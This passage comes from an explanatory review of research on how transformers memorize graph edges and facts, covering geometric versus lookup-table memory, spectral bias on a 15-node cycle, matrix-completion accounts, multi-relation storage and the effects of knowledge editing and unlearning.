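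The researchers don't settle why a larger starting scale favours the table, but the form of the score suggests an answer. An embedding of 512 numbers has a length of about 23 at a scale of 1 and 0.45 at a scale of 0.02. Because the embedding enters the score twice, the same small change in W moves the scores about 2,500 times as much at the larger scale. Training can then fit all the edges by changing W while the embeddings hardly move.

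The effects of the regularizers are harder to interpret. A weight decay of 10 is a thousand times the setting in the large-graph runs, so the table doesn't show what the ordinary amount does. The dropout run also used a learning rate ten times that of the run that produced the lookup table, and a higher learning rate alone tends to strengthen the geometry. Still, Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest from this pattern that the lack of pressure may be why the Transformer's geometry is less tidy than that of simpler models.

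Similar changes help with two-hop questions. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) studies training data that include statements linking an entity to itself. On more complex data these statements are no longer enough, but a small initialization or weight decay restores much of the accuracy on unseen combinations. In the earlier example, either change would move the model's internal state after reading "Kahlo, birthplace" closer to its state after reading "Mexico City", so that the second lookup can start from there.

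Weight decay and the scale of initialization also affect grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalizes only much later. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call graph memorization a minimal instance of grokking, with the lookup table as the early stage and the geometry as the late one. They are more cautious about a popular theory that grokking is a shift from "lazy" training, where the weights barely move, to "rich" training, where the network learns features. A lookup table doesn't fit the lazy stage, since the weights have to move substantially to store it.

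*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes the late stage differently, as fitting the remaining memorized facts into a reasoning path the model already uses. In its two-hop experiments, models follow the same path before and after grokking when the questions resemble those in training. Memorization still comes first in this account, but the facts need not change from a lookup table into a geometric map.

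### The matrix-completion explanation

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) identified a more specific mechanism in a related task. Their model learns the home cities of 80 people, four from each of 20 cities, and each city is paired with one language. The training data give the language for only one person from each city, and the model is tested on whether it can supply the language for the other three.

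They compared two versions of a one-layer transformer that can express the same functions. One keeps the output and value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, as separate factors, and the other merges them into a single matrix. (Noroozizadeh and colleagues mistakenly call the output and value matrices key-query matrices.) Both versions fit the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate factors got the missing languages right.

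Huang and colleagues traced the difference to what gradient descent implicitly minimizes. With a merged matrix and fixed attention, training leads towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. No training example requires nonzero entries for the missing languages, so those entries are zero in this solution and all 20 languages tie. With separate factors, training leads towards a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which favours a few shared patterns over many separate ones. Treating all four people in a group alike keeps this norm smaller and fills in the missing entries. Under some regularity conditions, the correct language then leads every other answer by at least √(1/3), or about 0.58, on a scale where the training examples lead by at least 1. The same mechanism can produce hallucinations, because it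 links facts that merely occur together as readily as facts with a real connection.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this explanation does not carry over to edge memorization, even though a geometry also stores the graph in factors, as a dot product of embeddings. In their reading, the explanation depends on gaps in the training data, because the model of Huang and colleagues is trained on some entries of a table of two-hop connections and has to fill in the rest. In edge memorization, the training data specify every link and every absence of a link, so there is nothing to fill in, yet a geometry still forms.

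They add that some preference for a small nuclear norm could still be at work, which considerably weakens their reply. Training on edges only requires neighbours to score higher than non-neighbours, so many different score tables fit the same graph. The theorem of Huang and colleagues concerns such differences between scores, and it can favour one solution over another even when no entries are missing. But it assumes two separate factors, whereas the models here use the same embeddings for input and output. Neither paper establishes whether a small nuclear norm would select the geometry when every edge is known.

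## Mathematical analyses of the learned geometry

Researchers do not yet know why training produces a geometry rather than a lookup table, but the shape of the geometry is easier to explain. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, the embeddings align with the leading eigenvectors of the graph, and a very simple model shows roughly how training can produce this alignment.

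### Eigenvectors of the 15-node cycle

An eigenvector of a graph gives each node a number so that the numbers of any node's neighbours add up to that node's own number times the eigenvalue, which is the same for every node.

On the cycle, the simplest eigenvector gives every node a 1. Each node has two neighbours, so the eigenvalue is 2. This eigenvector is trivial because it treats all nodes alike. The next two share the eigenvalue 1.83. One gives node j the number cos(24° × j) and the other gives it sin(24° × j), where 24° is a fifteenth of a full turn. Used as coordinates, the two numbers place the nodes in order around a circle of radius 1, and the dot product of two nodes depends only on how many steps separate them:

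| Steps apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product on the circle | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −0.98 |
| Adjacency matrix | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adjacency matrix is a sum of contributions from all 15 eigenvectors, weighted by their eigenvalues. For nodes more than one step apart, these contributions cancel to exactly 0. If a model keeps only the leading non-trivial pair of eigenvectors, the contributions no longer cancel, and the remaining values reflect how far apart the nodes are. A model trained on single edges can therefore gain information about the whole graph by discarding some of the information in those edges.

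Noroozizadeh and colleagues also explain this through longer walks. Raising the adjacency matrix to the power ℓ gives the number of ℓ-step walks between each pair of nodes. This keeps the eigenvectors the same and raises each eigenvalue to the power ℓ. The circle pair has 1.4 times the weight of the next pair, whose eigenvalue is 1.34, in the adjacency matrix, and about 22 times its weight in the matrix of ten-step walks.

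If the nodes have different numbers of neighbours, the relevant matrix is the negative graph Laplacian, which is roughly the adjacency matrix with each node's number of neighbours subtracted on the diagonal. On the cycle, both matrices have the same eigenvectors. Training tends to keep the leading eigenvectors, which is called the spectral bias.

### Zigzags

The argument about long walks leaves out negative eigenvalues. The cycle's most negative eigenvalue is −1.96, which is larger in absolute value than 1.83. Its eigenvectors roughly alternate in sign from one node to the next, so a model that uses them puts neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. The researchers see this alternating pattern in models with a layer between the embeddings, especially without weight decay, and in models with separate embeddings for input and output.

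A zigzag helps because the circle alone gives each node its highest score with itself, 1 compared with 0.91 for a neighbour. The training data contain no edges from a node to itself, so this raises the loss. Subtracting a tenth of the zigzag pair's scores lowers a node's score with itself to 0.90 and raises its neighbours' scores to 1.01, so the neighbours now score highest. Nodes two steps away drop to 0.58. A plain dot product of shared embeddings can only add such patterns, but a model with a matrix between the embeddings, or with separate output embeddings, can subtract them.

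Self-edges, which are training pairs such as "A A", remove most of the need for subtraction. On the cycle they add 1 to every eigenvalue, so the zigzag's eigenvalue becomes −0.96 and the circle's becomes 2.83. When the researchers added self-edges to TinyNN's training data, the zigzag largely disappeared. They suggest that this is also why statements linking an entity to itself help models with two-hop questions.

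They count zigzags as geometric memory under a broader definition, which requires only that a probe (a simple readout trained on the embeddings) can recover the global directions. This definition is so broad that it also covers embeddings that reproduce the whole adjacency matrix and give scores as local as a lookup table's. The zigzag nearly splits the graph into two groups, with almost all edges running between them. It is an open question whether this split helps a model reason.

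### How a two-layer model finds the circle

To study the geometry alone, Noroozizadeh and colleagues use a Node2Vec-style model, which scores each pair of nodes by the dot product of their embeddings, with no layer in between. A softmax turns each node's scores into probabilities for the next token. Each embedding has 100 numbers, far more than the graph has nodes. The model trains only on the edges, with the usual cross-entropy loss for next-token prediction and no regularizer. Even so, it learns to arrange both the cycle and the grid in two dimensions.

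Let V be the matrix with one embedding per row. Each step of gradient descent changes it by

ΔV = ηCV, where C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, P holds the model's predicted probabilities, and T holds the true ones, which on the cycle are ½ for each of a node's two neighbours.

If the random starting embeddings are long and nearly orthogonal, each node at first gives almost all its probability to itself. On the cycle, C then equals the adjacency matrix with −2 along the diagonal, so each eigenvalue is 2 lower than the adjacency matrix's. The eigenvalues are −0.17 for the circle pair and −3.96 for the zigzag. Each step multiplies the part of V along an eigenvector of C by 1 + ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a fixed C, the circle would keep 84% of its size after 100 steps and the zigzag 2%.

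However, C changes as the embeddings become less orthogonal. The probability assigned from each node to itself falls, and the eigenvalues of C rise towards zero. The leading eigenvalues reach zero first, and the corresponding parts of V stop shrinking while the rest continue to. Eventually V contains only the leading eigenvectors, and C is zero on them, so CV is zero and training converges.

On the cycle, a simple calculation shows that this resting point places the nodes on a circle of radius about 2.46, where each node gives 40% of the probability to itself, 24% to each neighbour and 5% to each node two steps away. These predictions differ from the true 50% for each neighbour, so C as a whole is not zero. But its errors cancel along the circle, and all other eigenvectors except the trivial one still have negative eigenvalues.

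The researchers fully derive only one of these steps, the update rule. They assume that the embeddings start out nearly orthogonal and, for some later steps, that the embeddings have equal lengths and all nodes have about the same number of neighbours. One crucial step relies on the observation that the predicted probabilities and the dot products keep the same eigenvectors throughout training. On a cycle, symmetry guarantees this as long as scores depend only on distance around the ring. A softmax does not preserve eigenvectors in general, and the researchers have no proof for other graphs. They also do not prove that the leading eigenvalues reach zero first.

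In their experiments, the trivial eigenvector has an eigenvalue slightly above zero, probably because nodes differ in their number of neighbours, so very long training would eventually pull all the nodes together. Training may therefore have to stop before that happens, although it doesn't have to stop early to keep the weaker eigenvectors out.

### Earlier theories of the same bias

The idea that embeddings follow leading eigenvectors is old, but earlier derivations rely on some pressure that this model lacks. Under squared error, a two-layer network learns the strongest patterns first, so it ends up with only a few if its embeddings are too narrow for more or if training stops early. But under cross-entropy, longer training removes the weaker patterns. Levy and Goldberg's 2014 analysis of word embeddings uses a third loss, negative sampling. It gives a formula for the dot products but does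 not describe the embeddings themselves.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) analysed cross-entropy in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. They added a penalty on large embeddings and studied what happens as the penalty shrinks to zero. In their theory, the embeddings grow without limit and only their directions converge, because a token that never follows a given context should have probability zero, which no finite score can achieve. Embeddings of contexts followed by the same set of tokens end up pointing in the same direction, however often each token occurs. A four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens, closely matched the predicted arrangement.

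In a follow-up, *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) interpret the leading components as concepts. In a small dataset about organisms, the first component separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. They also argue that models learn the leading components first, but this argument relies on a borrowed result about squared error.

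Noroozizadeh and colleagues find that the embeddings settle at a finite size, while Zhao and colleagues find that they grow without limit. Shared embeddings probably explain the difference. When a model uses the same vector for a node's input and output, lengthening that vector also raises the node's score with itself, which the loss penalizes.

### The contest with associative memory

The two-layer analysis explains the form of the geometry but gives little insight into why training produces it instead of a lookup table, because the model has no matrix W to hold an ordinary table. The model could hold a contrived table in its embeddings, with a separate dimension for every edge and a 1 in that dimension for the two nodes the edge joins. Neighbours would then score 1 and all other pairs of distinct nodes 0. For the cycle, this table would need only 15 of the 100 dimensions, yet training still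 produced the circle. The more important alternative, though, is the table that a deeper model can build in W within a couple of steps. W mixes the embedding dimensions, so the researchers can no longer follow each eigenvector separately.

The two-layer model provides a standard of comparison for the Transformer, whose geometry is visibly less tidy on the same tiny graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the Transformer has the same spectral bias, "adulterated" by some associative memory, and that its geometry could therefore be improved considerably. Unlike a Node2Vec-style model, a Transformer can also reason over its geometry, so a cleaner geometry might improve its implicit reasoning.

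The comparison is suggestive, but a messy picture need not mean that a lookup table is present. Part of the mess may arise because a Transformer can express zigzags that the two-layer model can't. The researchers also don't show that tidier embeddings lead to better path-finding, and they leave open how to measure the share of each kind of memory in a deep network.

### Many relations per subject

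The links in a cycle all represent the same relation, but facts about a person involve several, such as birthplace, occupation and native language. Ravfogel and colleagues study N subjects with R relations each, where a random one-to-one pairing determines the answers for each relation. In their construction, described earlier, the subject's embedding has R separate blocks, each containing the code for one answer. The MLP selects the requested block by subtracting a penalty from all the others, which sets them to zero.

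Each code takes 6 log₂ N numbers. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the construction needs embeddings of 1,153 numbers, but models trained by gradient descent memorized all the facts with 128. With embeddings frozen at random values, they needed 512. For eight relations, the researchers also measured how the smallest embedding size that worked grew as the number of subjects rose from 128 to 32,768. With trainable embeddings, it grew in proportion to log N, as the theory predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to N when the MLP's width was fixed, and to √N when the width could also increase.

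Several tests indicate that the trained models use the predicted mechanism. A linear map fitted on some subjects predicts the answers for other subjects from their embeddings almost perfectly, but does no better than chance when the embeddings are frozen. Changing the part of a subject's representation that encodes one answer changes the model's output for that relation and mostly leaves its outputs for other relations unchanged. The swap test, in which a frozen MLP retrieved many facts from a new set, also supports this mechanism. An MLP that stored the facts itself would have failed the test, as the MLPs from models trained with frozen embeddings did. The path-star experiments lack direct interventions like these.

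The errors are also consistent with this account. When embeddings of 24 to 48 dimensions were too small to store all the facts, 78–84% of wrong answers belonged to the right subject but the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. At just under 60% accuracy, this share was 84% with trainable embeddings and 39% with frozen ones.

This geometry differs from the circle. Each embedding is more like a record of the subject's own facts than a position on a map, and it need not contain information about subjects several links away. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that to follow such links without writing out the intermediate answers, a model must either store a great many answers in the embedding in advance or store facts in its attention and MLP weights. With R relations, a subject has Rᵏ possible questions of k steps, which is 65,536 for 16 relations and four steps. Their constructions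 without intermediate answers use k layers, with either embeddings of order Rᵏ log N or an MLP with width of order NR. If the model writes out each answer, one layer and embeddings of order R log N + k are enough.

The theorem requires at least two relations, so it does not contradict success on ten-node paths. Tracing a path-star graph from leaf to root repeats a single relation, "parent of". With R = 1, Rᵏ is 1 for any number of steps, and the part of the bound that contains the factor R − 1 no longer requires storage. The embedding only has to identify the path, which takes about 13 bits for 10,000 paths. The theorem is more relevant to questions that combine different relations, such as what the calling code of Kahlo's birthplace is, than to path-star graphs.

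In experiments with 2,048 subjects and embeddings of 256 numbers, models that wrote out the intermediate answers were almost perfectly accurate, even with four steps and 16 relations. When models answered directly, accuracy fell sharply as steps and relations increased. The bound does not explain this drop, because a 256-number embedding satisfies it in every setting tested, even if each number stores only one bit. A lack of depth is a plausible cause, since the models had only one layer and the constructions for direct answers use one layer per step.

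Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same structure in five pretrained models, the largest being Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. They trained linear probes to predict the answer's output vector from the model's internal state after reading the subject. They repeated the test on three of the models with human-curated facts, keeping only those each model could demonstrably recall. On these facts, the probe at the best layer ranked the right answer first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. The signal was weaker in the input embeddings and usually peaked in the middle or later layers. These results show that linear probes can recover the answers from the internal states, but not that the models use the information this way. Some of the early signal could come from the names, since "Giuseppe" already suggests Italy.

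These results don't explain why training produces a geometric solution. The theorems show that a compact one exists, and the experiments show that gradient descent finds it. But the answers can still be read from trainable embeddings with 512 and 768 dimensions, sizes at which models with frozen embeddings can memorize the same facts. The puzzle raised by the tiny graphs therefore also arises with many relations.

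### Editing and unlearning

A lookup table stores each fact as one outer product, and subtracting it barely affects the others. On the circle, no separate term stores a single edge. Separating two neighbours requires moving at least one of them, which also changes its score with other nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore suspect that geometric memory makes it harder to edit facts or to unlearn them (make a model forget them), but they ran no experiments on either.

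*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about editing. The researchers trained a two-layer Transformer on 2,048 entities arranged in three independent cycles, with relations linking each entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. The model's internal representations formed rings. The researchers then used ROME, which changes one fact through a calculated update to the MLP's weights.

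When the new answer was one step from the old one, recall of facts that the edit should have preserved fell by about 2 percentage points. It fell by 67 points at two steps and by about 75 at three or four. Even correcting a fact that the model had got wrong reduced that recall by about 22 points on average. Across these corrections, accuracy fell most in the models with the most distorted rings.

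Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct when they edited the order of the months, for example by making August the month eight months after January. The further the false answer was from the true one, the more the ring of months broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning benchmark. They regard the results as strong evidence that the distortion causes the damage, but don't claim a formal proof. A distant edit may also require a larger weight change, which could do damage even if the model stored facts in a lookup table. Repeating the edits on a model with frozen embeddings would help separate the two causes.

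The damage may also depend on where the edit is made. ROME changes the MLP, and if the MLP is a selector shared by all subjects, altering it for one fact could disturb many others. Ravfogel and colleagues changed one subject's representation, which replaced a single answer and left the rest mostly unchanged, though they did not propose this as an editing method.

Unlearning could be harder, because a model that no longer outputs a node's neighbour may still embed the two nodes close together, and a probe or further training could then recover the link. This is conjecture, since none of these experiments tested unlearning.
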